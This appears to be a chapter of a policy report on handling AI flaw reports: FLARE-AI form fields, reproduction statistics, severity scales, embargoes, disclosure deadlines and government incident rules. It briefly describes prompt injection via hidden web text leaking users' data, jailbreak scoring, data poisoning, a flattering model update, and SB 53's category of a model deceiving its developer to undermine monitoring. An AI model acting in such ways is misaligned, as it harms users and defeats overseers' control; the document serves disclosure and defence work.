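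Companies and employees can send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't obtain the contents through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, though possibly without material the company considers a trade secret. This secrecy may reassure an employee who fears her employer will recognize her report in the news, but it also means she can't count on the state to make the problem public.

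A developer can promise support staff the same protection as the safety team, even if the statute doesn't require it. This takes little effort, and support staff may well be the first people in the company to notice a content flaw.

### What to ask for

Longpre and his co-authors proposed a standard report form for AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted people to be able to fill it in quickly, and developers to be able to validate, triage and reproduce the flaw from it. Many of the same researchers developed it into FLARE-AI after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. The main fields across the two versions are:

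| Field | What the receiver can decide with it |
|---|---|
| Reporter and contact details | Whether anyone can answer questions or agree a publication date |
| System, version and route to it | Which configuration to test, and whether another company's product may be at fault |
| Time and session identifier | Which version was running, and which logged conversation to read |
| Country | Which laws may apply |
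| Description | Whether this is a flaw or intended behavior |
| Potential policy violation | Which rule is at stake, and which team owns it |
| Steps to reproduce, and frequency | How to test, and how many attempts to make |
| Impact, and who bears it | How severe the flaw is, and who should handle it |
| Evidence files | Whether the claim looks sound enough to start testing |
| Publication status and plans | How long the developer has before the flaw becomes public |

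The system field needs to record more than a model's name, since a model such as Claude comes in several versions and modes. Longpre and colleagues found that most existing forms collect only the name.

The session identifier may be the most useful field in the paracetamol report because it lets the developer read the conversation, including anything the woman wrote earlier that changed the answer. Few users would know where to find it, and several developers wanted software to generate a link automatically. The developer should ask the user's permission to read the conversation, since it may contain details about her health.

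The designers changed other fields after the experts tried them. They renamed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original label seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing. They also split severity into harm to individuals and harm to society. A model that flatters its users, for example, may do little harm to each person but a lot across millions of conversations. Some academics objected to a field about the flaw's causes. Outsiders often can't tell whether the training data or a hidden instruction is responsible, so developers shouldn't penalize reporters who leave that field blank.

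FLARE-AI starts with a question about child sexual abuse material. Possessing or submitting such material can be illegal even as evidence, so a "yes" stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Few existing forms give guidance on this. Any developer that accepts uploads needs a similar check.

Reporters wanted shorter forms than recipients did. Existing systems ranged from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The FLARE-AI form has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all, and it hides questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant. Security researchers tested prototypes on real flaws they had found, which helped fix confusing wording. It is still unknown whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up triage. At its launch in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organizations, according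 to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). A developer can therefore copy the fields now but will still need its own form.

### Acknowledgement and reproduction

The acknowledgement should give the reporter a reference number and a date by which to expect a decision. Before anyone starts testing, a person should check whether harm is under way. Someone has to stop the password-guessing agent immediately, and the paracetamol answer may justify a temporary warning before anyone has confirmed the flaw.

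Google warns in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* that it may need more than a week to assess a report of abuse, because reviewers have to work out how a real attacker would behave and whether existing defenses would hold. That is a fair reason for a slow decision, but not for leaving the reporter without a reply in the meantime.

Next, an engineer tries to reproduce the flaw. Suppose she asks the paracetamol question 300 times and gets 300 safe answers. If the model gives the dangerous answer with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of 300 safe answers is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, 2 million similar requests a day would produce about 20,000 dangerous answers.

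If the true rate is 0.2%, or 4,000 dangerous answers a day, the engineer needs about 1,500 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because 0.998^1500 is about 0.05. For rare failures, dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives approximately the highest rate that is still plausible.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day on 2 million requests |
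|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 280,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 4,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |

Running a prompt 1,500 times is easy, but someone has to judge all 1,500 answers. If an automatic checker judges them and misses half of the dangerous answers, the engineer has to run the prompt about 3,000 times to get the same assurance.

The arithmetic also assumes that the engineer is testing the same system the reporter used. Say the woman tried again and got the bad answer 3 times in 20, while the engineer got it 0 times in 300. No single failure rate makes both results likely. At 3%, the engineer would have roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance of seeing no failures, and at 1%, the woman would have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing three. Most likely they were testing the model under different conditions. The woman may have mentioned her other medicines earlier in the conversation,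 or used a pharmacy's help desk that gives the model its own instructions. The engineer should look for the difference before she doubts the report.

An engineer who marks a report "could not reproduce" can therefore claim only something like "no failures in 300 attempts on this version with these settings, so the rate there is probably below 1%". That may be enough to give a harmless oddity low priority. It doesn't justify telling the reporter that the failure never happened, or closing a report of dangerous medical advice, where a rate of 1% would be far too high. The engineer can keep the report open, read the logged conversation and rerun it in full.

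### Duplicates

In a bug bounty, duplicate reports are mostly a nuisance. Google won't pay for issues it already knows about, and Stenberg (2026), in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, warns reporters that a project may have seen their flaw seven times before. Duplicates are also useful when the problem is a model's bad output, because forty independent reports of the same paracetamol answer give the developer evidence about its frequency that 300 clean tests might miss. The developer should merge the reports, keep the count, and send every reporter the eventual reply.

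Duplicate reports are harder to find for AI models than for software, where two reports often point to the same line of code. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood a system, and they suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording. But this can group a report of a wrong dose for adults with one of a wrong dose for infants, even though the infant error is more dangerous and may need a separate fix.

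### Severity

Reporters tend to overrate the severity of their own findings, while developers have an incentive to underrate it. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, quotes Stenberg's complaint that "every report is labeled critical". Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that the labs still contest the severity of FAR.AI's findings, set the timeline for updates alone and don't guarantee any action. A published severity scale gives reporters and developers shared criteria to cite when they disagree about a rating.

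Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems, as of November 2024, starts with the type of attack and its effect on security. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. It is Important if the victim has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, the scale gives no severity rating. Microsoft calls this a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

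As of March 2025, Google's abuse program rated flaws by impact and probability on a three-by-three grid. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, along with the number of users at risk. Probability covered what an attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim was to notice. Rewards ranged from public credit alone for a flaw rated low on both to as much as $13,337 for one rated high on both. According to Google's *What is an abuse risk?*, abuse that scales easily counts as high risk because it can reach more people.

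A chatbot might have two flaws: hidden text on a web page can make it send a user's medical questions to a stranger without the user clicking anything, and it gives the wrong dose of paracetamol. The ratings on Google's grid are estimates, since Google leaves the decision to a panel.

| Scale | Leaked medical questions | Wrong paracetamol dose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Critical | Content-related issue, with no severity rating |
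| Google's grid | High impact, medium or high probability | High impact, medium or high probability, if the grid applied |
| Google's program rules | Depends on the target and the attack | Out of scope, with a separate channel for content problems |

The two companies roughly agree on how to rate the leak. They would differ if the hidden text worked only in a feature that a few hundred people use. Google would then have a reason to lower its rating. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but it could still rate the leak Critical because its table doesn't include the number of users.

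Google's and Microsoft's systems differ more on the paracetamol flaw. Google's two questions work well for it. The harm is serious, many people take cold remedies, and the victim only has to ask a normal question and probably won't notice that the answer is wrong. The flaw is missing from Google's grid only because it falls outside the program's scope. Microsoft's table has no place for it unless an attacker was involved. If somebody had poisoned the training data to produce the same wrong dose, the danger to the person taking the tablets would be the same, but Microsoft would rate the flaw Critical because the model shows its output directly to other users.

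Google's newer AI program has since taken over these reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek says a single panel now reviews both abuse and security reports and pays the highest reward that either table allows. A researcher therefore loses less by choosing the wrong category, but the panel still does not rate reports of false medical advice.

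Jailbreaks have their own scoring scales. Mozilla's AI bug bounty, 0DIN, scores each technique from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of the score on the share of tested vendors affected, 15% on the share of tested models affected, and 30% each on the range of subjects the jailbreak unlocks and the quality of the harmful output. A jailbreak with full marks on the last two would score 6.65 if it worked at one vendor out of five and on one model in ten, and 10 if it worked everywhere. The extra points help in deciding which other companies to warn, but a competitor's resistance to the attack does not make the first vendor's users any safer.

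Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that enable hacking because developers had no agreed framework for describing how severe they are. The scale has five levels. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, the criteria are how much capability an attacker gains, across how many tasks, how easily the attacker could weaponize the jailbreak, and how easily others could discover it.

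More detailed scoring isn't always better. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, writes that curl uses four levels, from low to critical, because its maintainers don't believe in CVSS, the standard numerical score for software vulnerabilities. For a developer that receives both security and content reports, a grid like Google's seems the best starting point, provided it applies to every flaw. The developer can then use the failure rate from the reproduction step directly in the probability rating.

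### Assignment and reply

It is usually obvious which team should handle a security flaw, but it may be less clear for a content flaw, since the cause could be the training data, a safety filter or the instructions in one product. FLARE-AI can suggest a team, such as security, privacy, safeguards or user support, based on the reported impact. The developer still needs to put one named person in charge of each report, including those that no team is responsible for. If someone has already been hurt, that person should alert the legal team at once, because the developer may already be on a deadline to notify a government.

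The reply should state what the developer found, what severity rating it assigned and why, and what will happen next. Earlier research reviewed in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that slow responses, disputes over severity and limited feedback regularly frustrate people who report bugs. In one case, researchers told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language models. They received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time. A reporter who disagrees with a rating should be able to ask for a second opinion from someone who didn't assign it.

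### AI-written reports

Receiving and sorting reports takes staff time, and AI has made reports take much less effort to write than to check. The curl project has documented the effects in unusual detail. During 2025, it received a growing number of AI-generated junk reports. According to LWN, Stenberg tried several ways to deter them. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. On February 1, 2026, curl shut down its bug bounty.

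The junk reports then disappeared, but the volume kept rising. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all written with AI and most of them good. About 15 or 16% identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. More than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, which the end of curl's bounty can't explain. Better AI tools probably account for much of the improvement.

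Good reports created more work than bad ones. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He had to verify each claim and judge its importance. If the bug was real, he also had to write a patch, trace when the bug had entered the code, draft a public advisory and keep the reporter informed. About 15 or 16% of reports were confirmed, so he had to read six or seven long, detailed reports to find one vulnerability. He was working more than ever, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

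In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the curl project would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3. Curl assigns official vulnerability numbers, and the rules for organizations that do so require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg judged the risk small and went ahead. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. The feared backlog never came. In the first week after reopening, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, of low severity, according to Stenberg's weekly email of August 8, 2026. Other security teams he belongs to had no break and saw no real slowdown.

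The pause seems to have done little damage, but curl was also lucky. That autumn, a report of a serious flaw led the project to publish its next release a few weeks early. If that report had arrived on July 1, nobody would have read it for 33 days.

Each of these measures also burdens honest reporters. Requiring people to declare AI use penalizes those who tell the truth. A ban hurts an established researcher more than a spammer, who can return with another email address, and public shaming may scare off a beginner who has made an honest mistake. Ending a bounty takes money from people who did careful work. Google took a milder step in 2026, cutting some rewards for individual Android and Chrome bugs but expecting its total payments to rise, as Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports. The least burdensome measure is probably Stenberg's request that a human write the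 first paragraph, explaining in a few sentences what the problem is and what harm it does. He argues that anyone who can't do that hasn't understood the flaw well enough to report it. Even this request is harder to meet for someone writing in a second language.

AI developers can learn from how curl handles reports, but they shouldn't copy all of it. A company with millions of users can afford more reviewers than a volunteer project, so it would struggle to justify closing its intake for a month. Reports about AI models can also take more work to check, because a flaw that appears in 0.2% of answers can take about 1,500 attempts to reproduce. Rejecting reports because AI wrote them would be a mistake, since users who are ill or write poor English may well need a chatbot's help to write one.

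It makes sense to filter reports by evidence. An honest user can link to a logged conversation with one click, and reviewers can use the log to check whether the model gave the answer and whether the reporter coaxed it into doing so. Reports without a link should go to a person for a quick check rather than be discarded, because some reporters, such as an accounting firm that finds strange entries in its server logs, won't have a conversation to link to.

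## Coordinating the fix and the publication of a flaw

Once an engineer has confirmed a flaw, the developer has to decide what to change, when to tell others and how much to tell them. These decisions depend on each other, because a developer that can withdraw a bad model update the same day has little need for secrecy, while one that has to retrain the model may want to keep the flaw secret for months.

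### Choosing a response

In the paracetamol case, the developer has at least six options. Developers rarely publish how long their repairs take, so the times below are rough estimates for a hosted model.

| Response | In the paracetamol case | Likely time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Tell the model to ask about other medicines before giving a dose | Hours to days | The model may not always follow them |
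| Filter | Block answers that approve the combination | Days for a simple rule, weeks for a trained classifier | It misses some rewordings and blocks some safe answers |
| Product change | Show a dosing warning beside every answer about medicines | Days to weeks | Users may ignore it |
| Withdrawal | Return to an earlier model or switch off dosing advice | Hours to days | Users lose features that worked |
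| Retraining | Train the model on correct answers about combined remedies | Weeks to months | It may leave some cases wrong or create new flaws |
| Accepting the risk | Record the flaw and leave it | None | People keep getting the bad answer |

Developers often start with a quick measure and follow it with a slower one. On a Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to curb the flattery of users that an update had caused. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Developers can also accept the risk of leaving a flaw unfixed, which is reasonable if a model sometimes miscounts the letters in a word but very hard to defend if it recommends an overdose.

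A fix has to reach every version of the model in use. Companies that build on a model often stay on one version to keep their products stable. If a pharmacy chain's help desk still runs an older version, retraining the newest one won't help its customers. A filter on the developer's servers can cover both versions, so it is a good place to start.

### Checking that the flaw is gone

A test that finds no failures after the fix means little unless the engineer also measured the failure rate before it, because that rate determines how many attempts she needs. If the old rate was 0.2%, she needs about 15,000 attempts without a failure to show that the rate has fallen to a tenth of that.

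Running the same question thousands of times tests only one phrasing of it. If a filter always fails on 1% of the ways people might phrase a question and never fails on the rest, an engineer who picks one phrasing at random and runs it 1,500 times has a 1% chance of finding the gap. If she runs 300 randomly chosen phrasings once each, her chance is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). The duplicate reports that the developer merged earlier are a good source of phrasings because real users wrote them. She should set some aside before anyone builds the fix, so that she doesn't test the filter on the same examples used to build it.

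She also needs a set of questions the model should still answer. A filter that blocks every mention of too much paracetamol could block a parent asking what to do after a child has swallowed some.

Testing a jailbreak fix with random phrasings is not enough, because attackers will adapt to the fix. Someone has to try to defeat it, and the person who found the original jailbreak is an obvious candidate. Because the underlying weakness may remain, the developer should record a measured result, such as "this technique now works in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts", instead of calling the flaw "fixed". The developer should also keep the tests and run them on every new version, because later training can bring an old flaw back.

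### How an embargo works

An *embargo* is an agreement to keep a flaw's details private until a date that the finder and the developer agree on. Before then, the developer prepares its fix and notifies companies that build on its product so they can prepare their own protections. Participants often label documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, which runs from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The labels have no legal force, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains, so an embargo lasts only as long as everyone respects it.

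At least two embargoes broke in one week of October 2026. Details of a flaw called php2shell appeared on a public forum a day early, and a batch of Linux kernel bugs was posted to a public mailing list instead of the private one. The security company Akamai was more troubled by the race among vendors and researchers to confirm the flaw and publish after the first leak. Akamai reported that a researcher published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and that attempts to exploit the flaw began before most administrators knew about it.

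Advance notice can also be unfair. When researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, a few companies learned of it early and advertised that they were already safe, while Linux distributions had no time to prepare. An AI developer that warns only its largest customers would put its smaller customers at the same disadvantage.

### Ninety days, or fewer

The *CVD Guide*, which draws on CERT/CC's nearly three decades of coordinating disclosures, concludes that many of the field's controversies have no single right answer, though most vendors and researchers have settled on giving the vendor some time to fix a flaw before it is made public. The best-known period is the 90 days allowed by Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in other companies' software. Under the rules in Google Project Zero (2019), a vendor that released a fix in time got another 30 days before the details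 became public, so that users could install the fix, but a vendor that missed the deadline got no extra time.

Google and Anthropic are both moving to 30-day deadlines for serious flaws that they find in other people's software. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, they give much the same reason: AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same bug while the vendor is working on it. If an attacker has a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw each day, the chance that they find it is 36% over 90 days and 14% over 30. At 2% a day, those figures rise to 84% and 45%. As rediscovery becomes more likely, so does the risk that a long embargo will leave people who could protect themselves unaware of a flaw that attackers already know about.

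A shorter deadline helps only if defenders can apply patches in time. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that 45% of the IT service management providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). If a flaw's details are published after 30 days, these providers' customers could be exposed to attackers for two months before the patch is applied.

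That objection is much weaker for a hosted model, because users don't have to install anything. The argument for a longer embargo there is that retraining takes months and may not work, and a published jailbreak may keep working in slightly altered forms. But if the embargo ends only when the developer has a complete fix, it may never end, and in the meantime users can't take precautions against a danger they haven't heard about.

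A sensible policy would set separate deadlines for reducing the danger and for publishing the flaw. The developer should reduce the danger with a filter or a product change by the earlier deadline, perhaps 30 days. Some information should become public by the later one, perhaps 90 days, whether or not the flaw is fixed. How much is published can depend on how dangerous the details still are. The paracetamol flaw needs neither deadline, since keeping it secret protects nobody.

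### When the developer doesn't answer

A finder who gets no reply should try another way to reach the company, then hand the report to an outside coordinator and keep the original publication date. Anthropic follows roughly this rule when it is the finder. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to pass a report to an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence and to publish when the normal period expires.

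CERT/CC documented such a case in 2025 involving Retell AI, which sells software for building voice agents that make phone calls. A researcher, Keegan Parr, reported that the agents had too few safeguards, so criminals could use them for large-scale phishing calls. CERT/CC notified Retell AI on August 29 and four other makers of voice agents in late September. On November 24, 87 days after the first notice, it published a warning, *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), which recorded no statement from any of the five companies.

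Although no fix existed, the warning advised the public not to give sensitive information to voice agents, and developers to limit what agents may do and require human approval for risky or high-volume tasks. It was less useful to customers of the other four companies, because it listed those companies' status as "unknown". Retell AI's agents ran on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI was not on the list of companies notified, perhaps because the fault lay in Retell AI's own safeguards.

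### Flaws that affect many developers

Transferable flaws arise partly because developers train on overlapping data with similar methods, so three models might learn the same wrong paracetamol dose from the same web pages. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security response team at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says that a person who reports a problem in one system doesn't usually check whether others share the weakness.

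The finder should first tell the company whose product showed the flaw, and the model's developer if that is a different company. If she can safely try the same test on two or three other models, she can write to those developers too. To notify more developers than that, she needs help, partly because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that someone breaks the embargo is about 10% with 5 recipients and 33% with 20. Developers that can act should hear before those that can only wait for a supplier's fix.

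Longpre and Appel propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center to take over this coordination. It would receive reports and route them to everyone involved in the fix, including data providers, model developers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and help settle requests to extend it. Recipients could subscribe to reports on the subjects that concern them. In an example from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Meta would subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3" and government agencies to reports tagged with a cybersecurity impact.

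FLARE-AI now routes reports. When a reporter names a model, the system suggests its developer and the relevant security teams, coordinators and databases, and sends the report to those the reporter selects. It doesn't negotiate dates or check whether a fix works. It also keeps no central store of reports. Longpre and colleagues explain that a collection of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for attackers. A full coordination center would have to keep such a collection, at least for a while, to track repairs. It would also need the trust of competing companies, which a routing tool mostly doesn't need.

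### The bodies that exist

CERT/CC comes closest to the proposed center. It receives reports, including those from FLARE-AI, through the VINCE platform. Its staff and McIlvenny's AI team review each one and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that integrate the product. They can also issue a public vulnerability note and a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software vulnerability. This works well for something like the Retell AI report, but a biased or medically wrong answer fits less easily into a system that security engineers built to catalogue software vulnerabilities.

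The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into models, and dangerous capabilities, for example in biology or hacking. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). That restriction should make a company more willing to admit a weakness to its rivals.

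The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. This qualifies the finding by Longpre and colleagues that there is little evidence of developers sharing flaws with competitors. The sharing is confidential, and the forum has published no count of flaws shared or repaired. The members' agreement does not cover ordinary bad medical advice, and all Chinese developers and most small ones are outside it. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

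The US government created a third body, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in 2026. An executive order called for it on June 2, and the White House launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with companies that take part voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. An official said in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) that the aim was to stop organizations from wasting effort on the same vulnerabilities, confirm which ones are real, and have government and industry engineers rank and fix them.

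Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in software, so it does not obviously cover a jailbreak or a model recommending a wrong dose. It also can't order anyone to fix a flaw. At launch, the administration had not named the agency in charge of daily operations or explained how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A month later, experts told Geller that the government had promised too much, though the program could still help organizations decide what to patch first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

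As of 2026, someone who finds a transferable security flaw has a reasonable place to report it. If they instead find that five chatbots give the same dangerous medical answer, they can report it through FLARE-AI, but no body is clearly responsible for making sure that all five developers deal with it.

### Withholding dangerous details

The case for withholding details is strongest for flaws that help people make biological weapons. If a researcher publishes a way to make a model give detailed instructions for spreading a disease, close variants may keep working after the developer blocks that exact method, and people who run downloaded models may never apply a fix. One successful misuse could kill many people, and nobody can take back a published method. Most readers would gain little from the working details, because they only need to know that the weakness exists and whether the developer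 has dealt with it.

Some organizations already apply this reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share some safety tools and resources with other organizations that are too sensitive to release publicly. According to the disclosure policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the White House's cyber office was also drafting a framework in June 2026 for disclosing sensitive AI-generated findings that could serve both defense and attack.

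The objection to secrecy is that it also hides inaction. Outsiders can't tell a developer that has done nothing from one that has worked hard for six months, and the idle one has the stronger motive to call the details dangerous. Schneier made this complaint about software vendors in 2001, and it applies even to organizations that set their own deadlines. Around June 2026, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to software maintainers were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day limit. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as protecting users of software that nobody had patched. VulnCheck could see the delay only because Anthropic keeps a public list of what it has reported.

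Partial publication is the usual compromise. The finder or developer discloses that the flaw exists, which product it affects, the dates and the state of the repair, but withholds whatever would let a reader reproduce it. Google began a trial of this for software in July 2025. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, Project Zero would publish the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. The public could then see how long the vendor was taking.

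For each finding on its list, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but when Anthropic publishes them later, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the status once it has told the maintainer. It names the project only when the disclosure period ends, so until then users can't tell whether the flaw is in software they run. The list had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Its dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so the hash is weaker evidence of when Anthropic knew about a flaw than of what it knew.

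A developer could publish a dangerous jailbreak in the same way. For example, it could announce that on March 3 a researcher reported a method of getting answers on a prohibited biological subject, that a filter went live on March 20, and that an outside tester then found the method's success rate had fallen from 40% to 2%. The announcement would leave out the prompts and the answers. It might still encourage attackers to try the model, which is a reason to publish only after the filter is live. The outside tester matters most, because readers can't check the repair without seeing the flaw and need someone other than the developer to have seen both.

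### Flaws that models find in other people's software

AI developers have also become finders of flaws, because their models discover vulnerabilities in software that other people maintain. OpenAI's 2025 policy for reporting these vulnerabilities set no fixed disclosure deadline by default. Google and Anthropic set deadlines and are shortening them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

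| Date of report | Anthropic, high and critical severity | Anthropic, other flaws | Google Project Zero, all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| From January 1, 2027 | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| From February 2, 2027 | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| From January 3, 2028 | 30 days | 45 days | 30 days |

Google sets the same deadline for minor and serious flaws because it considers attackers at least as likely to find the minor ones. That may be true, but attackers can do more with a serious flaw, so Anthropic's approach seems to make better use of a maintainer's time.

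Anthropic gives maintainers 7 days if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and can extend its normal deadline by up to 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress. It generally waits 30 days after a patch appears before publishing full technical details. It labels reports that began with AI, generally has a person confirm each one, and includes a suggested patch where it can. It promises not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. Some maintainers want all the findings at once. For example, while Anthropic was still checking its first results on Firefox, Mozilla encouraged it to send everything in bulk without validating each crash.

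Few projects have as many staff as Mozilla. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them (71%) and, to Anthropic's knowledge, patched 629 (12%). The low patch rate partly reflects how recent many reports are, and some reports sent without outside review may be false alarms. Even so, it suggests that many maintainers would miss a 30-day deadline. Anthropic also has a backlog. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers after such review. It cites limited capacity as one reason for the delays.

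The strain extends well beyond Anthropic's reports. According to Hackaday, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 update, up from about a hundred in a normal month until recently, and credits AI for the volume. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which catalogues software vulnerabilities, described extra work at every stage from triage to repair. In response to Google's shorter deadlines, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers will eventually burn out and give up.

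Anthropic answers that AI can also help write the fixes. Even with an AI-written patch, a maintainer still has to understand the bug, test the change and release it. A developer that uses AI to find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them should expect to pay for some of the repair work, or to hold back its less serious findings until somebody has time for them.

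## Reporting incidents to governments

When a developer learns that its model has hurt someone or broken into somebody's computers, it has to work out whether it must report the event, to which government, by when, and what the report should contain. The answers differ a lot from place to place. Suppose a woman with a cold takes tablets on a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital. If she lives in France and the chatbot runs on one of the largest models, the developer probably has to report the incident to the European Union within 15 days. If she lives in California, the developer does not have to report it to the state.

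The table shows the rules in force or enacted as of December 2026. A dash marks a point to check in the official text.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from tampering with model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from public records law | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
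| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Much like California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | – | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from 2027 or 2028) | Much like California's | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life | State emergency management agency and attorney general | – | – |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice (in force) | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
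| EU, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority | Officials must protect trade secrets | Set by each member state |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | An AI agent breaks its operator's controls without instruction, or nearly does | None | NIST and the National Security Agency | – | None |

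### What California counts

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if somebody dies or is physically injured as a result.
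2. Actual "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", as opposed to the risk alone.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. Deception, where a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine its controls or monitoring, if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

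The second and fourth kinds depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

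The paracetamol answer would not qualify even if someone died from following it. A wrong answer isn't a loss of control in any ordinary sense, and one death is far fewer than 50. A thousand poisonings might not qualify either, because they would happen across a thousand separate conversations and the model would have done none of the three listed things.

Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed, and its definition is the hardest to apply. If a model deletes an entry from its activity log, for example, two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether that increases the risk of a catastrophe at all, let alone materially.

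### Filing a report in California

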